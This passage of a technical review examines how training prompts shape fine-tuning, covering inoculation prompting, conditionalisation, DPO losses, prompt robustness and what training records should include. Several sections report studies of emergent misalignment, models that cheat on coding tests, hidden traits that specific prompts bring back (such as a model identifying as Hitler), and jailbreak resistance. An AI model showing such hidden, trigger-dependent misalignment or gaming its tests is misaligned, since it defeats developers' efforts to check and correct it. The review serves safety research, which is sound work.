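If the training answers are all 100 words long and the training prompt would normally produce 400-word answers, the model's answers under other prompts become about half as long. If the training prompt would normally produce 25-word answers, they become about twice as long. The same training answers can therefore push the model in opposite directions, depending on the training prompt. A rule of this kind fit GPT-4.1 closely, with an R² of 0.98, and four other models followed similar rules.

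The effect was strongest when the training and inference prompts were the same, and it weakened as they became less similar. Writing a training prompt that requests the opposite of the behaviour in the data is therefore not an easy way to strengthen training. When Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh trained GPT-4.1 on short answers and then asked for short answers, the best of these contrasting prompts shortened answers by 19.0%, while training with no added prompt shortened them by 20.1%.

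The contrast also made the model less responsive to requests about length. The spread of answer lengths across inference prompts, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.81 before training. It fell to 0.29 after the model trained on short answers with a prompt requesting very long ones, but was 0.89 after training on the same answers with no added prompt. The rule may not extend to other behaviours. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to coding problems, cheating fell sharply whether the training prompt encouraged or discouraged it.

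### Conditionalisation as another explanation

The main objection to these results is that they may come from conditionalisation. The model may tie everything it learns to the fixed text in its training prompts, whatever that text means. Removing the text at inference would then weaken the unwanted trait for a reason unrelated to inoculation. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested this by repeating and extending seven setups from the two inoculation papers, all with SFT. Some models were trained with an inoculation prompt, others with an irrelevant one such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and others with thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt.

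In one setup, the training answers were playful and in French, but only the French was wanted. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits. Rephrasing the instruction brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. Irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits, partly or completely.

Three other setups involved emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The ratings in this table come from the study itself.

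| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait | Inoculation suppressed the wanted trait too | Rephrasing restored suppressed traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong evidence | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Exploiting a stated criterion | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
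| Python problems with one visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Rephrasing usually restored the unwanted trait along with the wanted one, so it didn't simply improve inoculation. For insecure code it eliminated the benefit.

There were exceptions. With Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over better to chat requests. In two variations where the wanted trait was citing sources, inoculation didn't suppress the citing, and rephrasing restored only the unwanted trait. Each plotted result came from a single random seed, so the agreement across several setups is more persuasive than any one comparison, which could be due to chance.

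The original papers contain evidence that a prompt's meaning also matters. In the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, four unrelated instructions did much worse than the instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, as did a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors had no such effect. According to the conditionalisation study, inoculation has a real effect of its own, and conditionalisation adds to it by an amount that varies between setups.

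It also points out another possible confusion, which is that if an instruction describes exactly what every training answer does, the model may already follow it and learn nothing. In the study's insecure-code setup, an instruction of this kind was the only inoculation prompt that worked. The result can also depend on which tokens count towards the loss. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that, under SFT, inoculation suppresses co-occurring traits more strongly when the loss includes the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's.

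Whichever explanation is right, the suppressed trait can come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that had learned to identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the models identified as Hitler without this prompt, but they did so 90% of the time with it. Close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back, though the original prompt without the words "well-known" or "20th-century" did not.

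It is hard to predict from the wording alone which prompts will do this. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor was how closely a prompt's internal representation in the trained model resembled that of the inoculation prompt. This finding is a correlation and covers only two behaviours. The problem also occurs outside SFT. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with inoculation prompts that contained a new, specially learned token. Mentioning a quarantine in the system prompt raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to 0.51 on tests similar to its training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others.

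Two proposed variants are meant to limit these side effects. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English instruction with a learned token, then removes the token before release so that users can't bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction. The method reduced cheating on tasks but failed on sycophancy and harassment, and the paper's analysis indicates that it hides the behaviour without deleting it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) puts the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives the clean examples a variety of other prompts to preserve the wanted trait.

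### Removing Qwen's identity prompt

A developer can make the training and inference prompts differ just by changing a default setting. When training data contain no system prompt, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's chat template adds one that begins "You are Qwen". In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed this prompt during SFT and kept all other training settings the same. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

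Tagade and colleagues found that removing the identity prompt reduced emergent misalignment with all three of their datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art. Misalignment fell by more than half with the financial advice. They conclude that emergent misalignment works by disrupting the model's established identity, and that the identity prompt makes this easier.

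Conditionalisation could also explain the result. If the tests used the default system prompt, as the paper's comparison of defences did, then removing it from training created a mismatch between training and testing. In the conditionalisation study, misalignment from insecure code fell similarly when training used Qwen's default prompt and testing used "You are a helpful assistant". Testing both of Tagade and colleagues' models with and without the identity prompt would help to separate the explanations. If the prompt matters because of identity, the model trained without it should be less misaligned in both tests. If the mismatch is the cause, each model should be more misaligned when the test matches its training.

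### Tests with DPO and other preference losses

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (January 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods, including SFT, inoculation prompting, DPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They didn't combine inoculation prompting with DPO. They measured accuracy on each task and how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeeded.

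They recommend inoculation as a practical default. After training with inoculation on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K data, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 73.5% accuracy, and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. With ORPO, the figures were 60.0% and 8.7%. But averaged over all amounts of training, jailbreaks on the GSM8K models succeeded 10.1% of the time after inoculation, 9.1% after DPO and 8.5% after SFT. The 95% margins of error are between 1.2 and 1.4 points, so these averages don't show that inoculation is safer than DPO. In a test of personality traits such as narcissism, inoculated models drifted about as much as those trained with ordinary SFT.

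The comparison is also hard to apply to either method as usually defined. The DPO formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues give has no reference model. Their version of inoculation added a request for bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy, to half the training prompts, but the answers were apparently ordinary correct solutions. That trains the model to ignore the request, which is closer to the contrasting prompts in the window-shifting experiments than to the Spanish example.

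In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation within DPO. They planted five traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, in the data for separate training runs of Llama 3.1 8B. For SFT, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to show the trait. For DPO, they wrote new pairs for 5% of the prompts, with the trait in the chosen answer and a neutral rejected answer. The planted traits were less common after DPO with inoculation than after ordinary DPO on the same data, though the size of the reduction varied by trait.

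This is the most direct evidence that inoculation can work with preference pairs. But the comparison didn't include a model trained with an irrelevant prompt, so conditionalisation could explain some of the reduction.

Inoculation worked less well on a problem that was already in the data. DPO on Dolci, the public dataset that Bhalla and colleagues used, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation gave no consistent improvement, and often none, so they dropped it from those experiments. Subtracting a score for the unwanted behaviour from the reward worked better. One possible reason is that each planted trait clearly separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones, while natural traits come mixed with many others.

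### Should inoculation work when the loss includes a rejected answer?

The formula for the DPO loss suggests that inoculation works differently under DPO than under SFT, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose the chosen answer in a pair flatters the user, the rejected one doesn't, and the developer adds "Flatter the user" to the training prompt. Under SFT, the instruction makes the flattery more likely from the start, so the model has less to learn. Under DPO, the reference model receives the instruction too, so the reference margin includes any advantage the instruction gives the chosen answer, and the loss subtracts that margin.

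The pair's weight therefore still starts at 1/2. The model now assigns the flattering words a higher probability, so they contribute less to the gradient, but it assigns the rejected answer's words a lower probability, so they contribute more. As a result, DPO lacks much of the reduction in training pressure that Tan and colleagues use to explain inoculation.

Inoculation could still work under DPO if the model learns to flatter mainly when given the instruction, so that little of the flattery carries over to the plain prompt. This would be a form of conditionalisation, and the wanted qualities of the chosen answer could also remain tied to the instruction.

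The effect should also depend on which answer has the trait. If both answers flatter the user equally, most of the flattery's effect on the margin cancels, so there is little to inoculate against. If only the rejected answer flatters the user, the pair already discourages flattery, and adding an instruction to flatter trains the model to disobey that instruction. That might reduce flattery further under other prompts, as in the window-shifting experiments, but could also make the model worse at following instructions. A real dataset probably contains pairs of all these types, so adding one instruction to every prompt would have mixed effects.

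Bhalla and colleagues' appendix gives a modified loss that would restore the missing reduction in pressure. Write x for the plain prompt and x_s for the same prompt with the inoculation instruction. The loss is

−log σ(β[m(x) − m_ref(x)] + λ[m_ref(x_s) − m_ref(x)])

where λ is a constant that the developer chooses. The second term measures how far the instruction alone raises the reference margin. Suppose that it raises the margin by 20, and that β and λ are both 0.1. The pair's first weight is then σ(−2), or 0.12, instead of 0.5. In the earlier example with two possible answers and judges who favour one of them 90% of the time, the optimum would raise the margin by about 2 instead of 22.

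With this loss, the model under training receives only the plain prompt, so its behaviour can't come to depend on a special training instruction. But the smaller weight applies to the whole pair, so the model would also learn more slowly from anything good in the flattering answer, and would have to learn those qualities from pairs that don't involve flattery.

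## How can training be made less dependent on one wording?

A developer who wants a model to work with many prompts should train it to respond the same way when only the wording changes, such as from "Select the best answer" to "Choose the correct option". The model should still adjust its response when the instruction itself changes, such as from "Think step by step" to "Reply with one letter only".

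A method that makes a model respond consistently to paraphrases can also make it worse at following different instructions. Suppose a model answers the planet question with a bare letter 95% of the time when the prompt asks for one letter, and 5% of the time when it asks for reasoning. A developer then penalises any difference between the model's answers to the two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2, or 0.69. For the choice between a bare letter and a longer answer, the penalty is 0.49. The model could reduce it to zero by giving a bare letter half the time under both prompts, but it would then follow neither instruction reliably. The penalty would not cause this problem if the two prompts were paraphrases.

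### Training on many wordings

The simplest way to pursue the first aim is to train on many wordings of the same instruction instead of looking for a single low-loss one, as Shi and colleagues did. Variety should also make a behaviour less likely to become tied to one wording. In the inoculation experiments, replacing a fixed training instruction with thousands of rephrasings usually brought back traits that the fixed instruction had suppressed.

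In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several versions of this approach under SFT. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, each with a set of prompt templates. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, using Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer.

Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 with the worst test templates when trained with one template per dataset, and 0.363 when trained with many templates but only one in each batch. The same change raised Qwen3 0.6B's score from 0.308 to 0.449. Training for longer with a single template didn't produce the same gains. The larger models benefited less, and several of the multi-template methods significantly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's worst-template score. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained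 large, at 40% to 57% of performance.

Putting every template for an example into the same batch narrowed the gap, but mainly by lowering the best score. To find out why, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the gradients for different templates and found an average cosine similarity of 0.54. If the gradients were equally long, a small step that reduced the loss on one wording would reduce the loss on another by about half as much. But for 57% to 64% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs.

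In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) estimates that ordinary averaging of gradients across wordings cancels about a fifth of the gradient's magnitude, and proposes two ways to reduce this cancellation. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest entries in each wording's gradient, finds the majority sign for each parameter and averages only the entries with that sign. Prompt-DARE discards entries at random and rescales the rest, then applies the same majority-sign averaging. In models where training updated all the parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance of each example's score across wordings, with little loss of overall accuracy.

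The thesis also gives a reason not to rely on one well-chosen wording. On average, 54% of the variation in scores on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. A wording that helps with one example can therefore hurt with another, and few wordings are best or worst across all examples.

All of these results come from SFT. DPO's gradient depends on the difference between two answers, and nobody appears to have measured whether gradients from different wordings conflict as much in DPO as they do in SFT.

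### Varied prompts in Nemotron

NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models on varied prompts. *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, an NVIDIA note for developers, reports that early versions' accuracy on internal science and maths benchmarks shifted by up to 15 percentage points depending on how the prompt was phrased. In its example, a model scored 82% with "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?". NVIDIA attributes this to training data with only one style of prompt, which can make a model put its answer in the wrong format when the wording changes.

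NVIDIA's method divides a prompt into a preamble, a problem and a format instruction, and varies everything except the problem. It starts from five handwritten preambles and ten answer formats, which give 50 combinations. For each new prompt, software picks a sentence type, a tone, a level of strictness, a length, a subject area and one of eight ways to order the parts, which allows 3,240 combinations. A language model writes the prompt, and further model calls check it. One check tests whether the format instruction matches the pattern that software later uses to extract the answer. Between 15% and 20% of the prompts fail at least one of the pass-or-fail checks.

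In the example configuration, a quarter of the multiple-choice questions get one standard prompt and the rest get a random prompt from a pool of 1,000. NVIDIA chose this ratio after internal tests, in which too few standard prompts made the model worse at the standard format and too many left it sensitive to changes in prompt wording.

The method adds these prompts to existing SFT data, and the published steps don't include rewriting the stored answers. If a new prompt calls for the letter in double brackets but the stored answer has it in a box, the example teaches the model to ignore the format instruction, which would serve the first aim at the expense of the second.

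*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly half as much variation between prompts on four benchmarks. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives prompt sensitivity figures for the same four. It averages a model's accuracy over eight runs with each prompt, then takes the standard deviation across prompts, so a lower figure means the model is less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

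| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition maths | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Nemotron 3 Nano averages 0.61, less than half of GPT-OSS 20B's 1.38 but almost the same as Qwen3's 0.62. These models come from different developers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of varied prompts. To do that, NVIDIA would need to compare two copies of Nemotron, one trained with varied prompts and one with a single wording. Sensitivity seems to have fallen a great deal since the early scores of 82%, 78% and 74%, which have a standard deviation of about 4 points. But the benchmarks differ, and the model changed in many other ways. The released model was also trained with SFT and reinforcement learning,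 not DPO.

### A judge model trained on rewritten templates

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did use DPO with varied instructions in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, where they trained Qwen2.5-32B to decide which of two answers is better. They had GPT-4o rewrite the judging instructions for each question, changing the judge's role and sometimes other features, including the criteria (25% of the time) and the output format (15%). About 60% of the instructions were in Chinese and the rest in English.

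Yu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on judgments by GPT-4o. For DPO, they chose questions that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently. The model wrote six judgments for each instruction, and the researchers paired a correct judgment with an incorrect one. Both judgments in a pair were therefore responses to the same instruction, in whatever language and format it specified.

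On RewardBench, a test for judges, the model scored 87.7% after SFT and 92.7% after DPO. Its score changed little between a standard English prompt, a short Chinese prompt and a detailed Chinese one. Yu and colleagues credit the rewritten templates for this stability, but they didn't train a model on a single template for comparison, so Qwen2.5-32B might have been just as stable without the rewriting. They also tested only three prompts, and the detailed Chinese one resembled the training instructions.

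### Including the prompt in the SFT loss

Another approach leaves the prompts alone and changes the loss in the SFT stage before DPO. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the prompt's tokens and the answer's tokens separate weights:

loss = −[λ_p × (log-probability of the prompt) + λ_r × (log-probability of the answer)] / (number of tokens with a non-zero weight)

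The usual SFT loss gives prompt tokens a weight of zero (λ_p = 0) and response tokens a weight of one (λ_r = 1). The researchers tried 35 combinations of these weights on five models and three datasets, making 525 models in all. The best combination raised average benchmark scores by 6.55% relative to the usual loss. Performance was generally best with λ_p between 0 and 0.5 and λ_r between 0.5 and 1.

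They also measured robustness with the Prompt Sensitivity Index (POSIX), which reflects how much the log-probability of a model's response changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. The replacements contain spelling errors, different wording or a different format. The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and often made a model more sensitive than it had been before SFT. Lower values of λ_r consistently reduced sensitivity.

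A low index isn't enough by itself, because a model that ignored its prompts completely would get a perfect score. The index also measures probabilities, so a model can improve on it without answering more questions correctly. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate λ_r as a compromise between robustness and performance.

They then trained all 525 models by DPO on UltraFeedback. Benchmark scores after DPO were 8.01% higher with the best weights for each model and dataset than with the usual SFT loss, but that figure comes from picking the best of 35 models after seeing their results. The gain was 2.44% with the weights that had been best before DPO, which a developer could choose in advance.

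Some of the largest gains also came from cases where DPO made the model worse. After SFT with the usual loss on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 45.5 before DPO and 28.9 after it. The best weights raised the score after DPO to 37.4, a gain of 29%, but this was still lower than before DPO. The sensitivity figures are for the SFT models, so they don't show whether the improvement in robustness survives DPO.

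### Teaching a model to follow different system prompts

For the second aim, preference pairs have an advantage over SFT data because the rejected answer can be an example of disobeying the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt is to explain things to a young child, and the user asks why Mercury has the shortest year. The chosen answer is a simple explanation. The rejected answer is an accurate technical one, written for a system prompt that specifies an audience of professional astronomers. Both answers suit the question, so they differ mainly in which system prompt they follow.

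Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used pairs of this kind in a DPO dataset of about 30,000 pairs from three sources:

| Source | Pairs | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails | 9,968 | The worst of three answers by a weaker model, Mistral 7B Instruct |
| Multifaceted Collection | 10,000 | An answer to the same question that follows a different system prompt |
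| Tülu 3 Persona IF | 10,000 | An answer to a version of the request with looser constraints |

The first source uses realistic system prompts, collected from public chatbots, that give the model rules to follow. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers to messages that either fitted the rules or conflicted with them.

Before DPO, the models went through SFT. One version used data with generic system prompts. Another, which Mu and colleagues call SFT+, used about 150,000 examples from eight sources, including realistic system prompts, personas, tool use and attempts to override the system prompt. They followed SFT+ with DPO or with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model and adjusts for answer length. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

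| Test | SFT | SFT+ | SFT+ and DPO | SFT+ and SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following realistic system prompts | 38.9 | 46.0 | 64.9 | 48.5 |
| Ignoring examples of unrelated tasks | 21.2 | 24.6 | 66.7 | 28.4 |
| Obeying rules in games and security tasks | 62.9 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Protecting an access code | 65.7 | 73.1 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| Following precise format instructions | 52.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 63.2 |

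DPO produced much larger gains than SimPO on three of the five tests. The comparison isn't quite even, because SimPO was unstable at DPO's learning rate and the researchers had to train it at a tenth of that rate.

DPO also made some models worse. Qwen 2.5 7B's score for protecting an access code fell from 63.9% to 54.9%. On the test of rules, Olmo 2 7B's score fell from 76.9% to 69.5%. In the basic part of that test, it respected prohibitions less often (59.6% of cases, down from 92.9%) but did what the rules required more often (81.2%, up from 60.4%). DPO seems to have made this model more willing to act, even when the rules forbade it.

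Mu and colleagues trained on all three sources together, so the results don't show how much the 10,000 pairs with different system prompts contributed. The RealGuardrails pairs could account for much of the gain, because their chosen answers came from a far stronger model than their rejected ones did.

An appendix to *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a smaller DPO experiment that made the labels depend on the system prompt in another way. It trained a model not to call tools that it didn't have. The system message listed tools in some examples and none in others. When it listed tools, the label depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In one group of examples without tools, any answer that tried to call a tool was labelled as rejected. After 50 training steps, the rate of imaginary tool calls on GPQA fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. The loss also included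 a small SFT term and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Both reported tests were without tools, so they don't show whether the model still used tools as readily when it had them.

The DPO loss suggests an improvement to pairs like the one about Mercury, which is to include each pair in both directions. Let s₁ be the system prompt about children and s₂ the one about astronomers. Write Δ(s) for the relative margin of the simple answer over the technical one under system prompt s. The simple answer is the chosen one under s₁ and the rejected one under s₂, so the combined loss is

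−log σ(βΔ(s₁)) − log σ(−βΔ(s₂))

If training changes the model's preference equally under both system prompts, Δ(s₁) = Δ(s₂), and the combined loss can't fall below its starting value of 2 log 2. The model can therefore reduce the loss only by responding differently to the two prompts. With the first pair alone, it could reduce the loss by preferring simple explanations under either prompt. These conclusions follow from the formula, but Mu and colleagues didn't compare one-way pairs with two-way pairs.

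Similar pairs can also teach a model to ignore text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a DPO baseline in which the model answers each request twice, once plain and once inside a wrapper such as a jailbreak. The model is then trained on the wrapped prompt, with the answer to the plain request as the chosen response and the answer to the wrapped request as the rejected one. It learns to respond as if the wrapper weren't there. This is useful against jailbreaks, but if the wrapper were "Reply with one letter only", the same procedure would train the model to ignore a legitimate instruction.

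### Penalising differences between paraphrases

A more direct way to make a model ignore differences in wording is to add a penalty to the loss. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested two such methods with SFT. PPCL penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for different wordings of a prompt. CoIN brings the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together.

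Neither method reliably did better than training on varied templates alone, although CoIN had the highest average score with Qwen3-8B. On new examples of the trained tasks, PPCL gave the two Llama models the most consistent outputs of any method. On unseen tasks this advantage disappeared, and PPCL made Llama 3.2 1B less consistent than any other multi-template method did. The researchers didn't tune the strength of the penalties for every model, so better settings might have improved the results.

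Nobody appears to have published a DPO variant that penalises differences between a model's answers to paraphrases of the same prompt. Mohamed and Khan's *Sem-DPO* (2025) trains models to rewrite prompts for image generators while keeping them close to the user's meaning. It doesn't make answers agree across wordings, although its name might suggest that it does.

There is a reason to want such a variant. Training on two wordings doesn't necessarily close the gap between them. In the earlier example with reference margins of −2 and +1, equal progress left the policy margins still 3 apart. A developer could add the penalty

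λ[m(x₁) − m(x₂)]²

where x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty has to use the policy margins. If it used the relative margins, it would be zero in this example and would preserve the original gap.

Another option is to compute the reference model's scores under the stronger wording, even for pairs trained under the weaker one. Pairs under the weaker wording then get extra weight in training until their margin catches up. Both ideas are inferences from the DPO loss, and would suit only wordings that should produce the same answer.

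### Building a DPO dataset with varied wrappers

The table sets out a procedure for adding varied wrappers to a DPO dataset, and shows which steps researchers have tested with DPO.

| Step | Tested with DPO? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the question, the options and the correct answer fixed. Vary the instruction's wording and position, and the format request. | Partly | Yu and colleagues varied judging instructions, but had no model trained on a single template. NVIDIA varied prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. |
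| 2. Sort the wrappers into those that mean the same and those that should change the answer. | No | The two aims require different pairs. |
| 3. Use the same wrapper for both answers in a pair. | Standard practice | DPO's derivation requires a shared prompt. |
| 4. Reuse answers across wrappers that mean the same. Regenerate or edit them when a wrapper asks for another format, length, language or role. | Not directly | Yu and colleagues generated judgments under each rewritten instruction. Zhang and colleagues got better scores in six of seven languages when the prompt matched the chosen answer's language. |
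| 5. Add pairs whose rejected answer suits a different wrapper. | As part of a mixture | Mu and colleagues' gains came from three sources of pairs together. |
| 6. Include those pairs in both directions. | No | The combined loss rewards only a difference in behaviour between the wrappers. |
| 7. Keep one standard wrapper for some of the pairs. | No | NVIDIA used it for 25% of multiple-choice questions in SFT data. |

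It is also unclear whether each pair should appear once in a random wrapper or several times in different wrappers. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, found that repeating prompts with different answers didn't necessarily improve DPO, and that diverse, unique prompts worked better. This favours using each pair once, but the experiment repeated whole prompts instead of putting the same question in new wrappers. Sadrieh and Štefánik's advice to use one template per batch is also untested with DPO.

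For the planet question, the existing chosen answer might be an explanation ending in (B), and the rejected answer an explanation ending in (A). Both can stay unchanged under "Choose the correct option" and "Select the best answer". Under "Reply with one letter only", the developer should replace them with "(B)" and "(A)". A second pair under that wrapper can teach the format, with "(B)" as the chosen answer and the correct explanation as the rejected one. Under "Think step by step", this second pair is reversed, so the explanation is chosen and the bare "(B)" is rejected.

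## What should be recorded and tested if the prompt is part of the training specification?

A training specification is the information another developer would need to train an equivalent model. For DPO, it normally covers the preference pairs, the starting model, the loss, and settings such as β and the learning rate. The argument for adding the training prompt is that every log-probability in the DPO loss depends on it. Two runs that differ only in their prompt wrappers therefore minimise different functions and generally end with different weights, so a description that omits the wrapper doesn't determine which model results.

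Changing the wrapper's wording changes the weights, but that alone doesn't make the wrapper part of the model's design. Changing the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, also changes the weights, and few people would call the seed part of the design. A sceptic can argue that wording effects are small compared with the variation between seeds, so developers can ignore the wrapper too.

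### Wording effects and seed noise

Results from SFT give the sceptic some support. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of training data or method they had measured. With single runs this noisy, the gap of 1.2 to 3.0 points that Shi and colleagues found between the highest-loss and lowest-loss wordings would be undetectable.

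Formatting errors may explain much of the low score. In that run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt requested, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. The models otherwise behaved similarly. All three reasoned in Greek, with median lengths between 132 and 152 words.

Results may vary less between seeds after SFT followed by DPO than after SFT alone. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, then measured which party's answers each model tended to give. Across three seeds, the typical standard deviation was 2.3 to 4.2 points after SFT and 1.2 to 2.3 points after SFT followed by DPO. The study measured agreement with opinions, so these figures may not carry over to accuracy.

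Runs with different seeds can also get the same overall score but differ on parts of a test. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on one group of 200 questions. Two runs with KTO, a related method that learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall but differed more on that group, scoring 35.0% and 41.5%.

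The amount of seed noise determines how many runs a test of wording needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula

n ≈ 2[(1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ]²

where n is the number of seeds for each condition, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a wording effect of 3 points, n is 46 if σ is 4.4 points, as in their three runs, but 10 if σ is 2 and only 3 if σ is 1. Three runs also estimate σ very loosely. Their 95% interval for it stretches from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

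Researchers could settle the dispute by training models with DPO, using several wrappers and several seeds for each, then comparing the spread between wrappers with the spread between seeds. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for wrappers and 4 for seeds. If the published recipe doesn't specify the wrapper and a developer uses a different one, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 4²), or 4.1 points instead of 4.0, so the omission makes little difference. If the standard deviations are instead 4 points for wrappers and 1 for seeds, the total is 4.1 instead of 1.0, and the recipe omits the main source of variation in the score.

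The wrapper should be recorded even if seed noise turns out to be larger than its effect, because averaging over repeated runs reduces seed noise but not the wrapper's effect. A wrapper can also change behaviour elsewhere while leaving accuracy on the trained task unchanged, as in Shi and colleagues' SFT experiments. Some text in training prompts has effects far larger than any plausible seed noise, as Jia and Wu's answer-marking notes did under DPO, though those notes gave away the answer and an ordinary paraphrase doesn't.

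The sceptic's reply is a fair reason to skip a resource-intensive test of wording, but a poor reason not to record the wrapper, since recording it takes only a few lines of text.

### What to record

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Generation prompt | The full text given to the models that wrote the answers, including any system prompt | If the training prompt lacks an instruction that shaped the answers, the model may learn to follow it by default |
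| Judge prompt | The criteria, the order of the answers and the rule for choosing pairs | These decide which differences DPO rewards |
| Training prompt | The exact wrapper for each example, and the share of each wrapper if they vary | This is the x in the loss |
| Chat template | Its version, the tokeniser settings and any default system prompt | Software can add text that isn't in the data file |
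| Reference prompt | Whether the reference model received the same tokens, and when the developer computed its scores | A different prompt changes the margin that the loss subtracts |
| Inference prompts | Every prompt tested, with the sampling settings and the rule for extracting answers | The results may not hold under other prompts |

A record should include a few complete examples as token sequences, because the visible text can be misleading. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes two spellings of the markers around the model's reasoning. Both produce the same tokens, but the different spellings repeatedly caused problems in the developers' tools, and the developers now treat the token numbers as authoritative.

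They also had a more serious problem with tokens. A training stage after DPO seemed to damage the 70-billion-parameter model, especially at mathematics, so they left that stage out of the release. They later traced the damage to tokeniser settings that differed between DPO and the next stage, and training was stable once the settings matched. The mismatch changed how text became tokens without changing the wording of any instruction, and it had at first looked like a fault in the training method.

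### What open DPO releases publish

The Apertus developers publish much of this record. They name the source of their DPO prompts, the 24 models that wrote answers for the fixed dataset and the model that judged those answers, and they give the judging prompts in an appendix. They also disclose that, for conversations without a system message, the training template inserted an empty system block, while the released template inserts a short system prompt naming the model and the kinds of input it accepts.

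A user who types only a question therefore gives the model a different prompt from the one it would have had in training. The default text is partly familiar to the model, since about 250,000 of the SFT examples referred to the Apertus identity, mostly in system prompts. But removing Qwen's identity prompt during SFT changed how misaligned the resulting models were, so it would be worth testing Apertus with and without its default text.

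The description of the preference data leaves out whether the 24 models had a system prompt when they wrote their answers. This matters for the 70-billion-parameter model, which trained on that fixed dataset first. The 8-billion-parameter model trained only with online DPO on its own answers, where generation and training normally use the same prompt.

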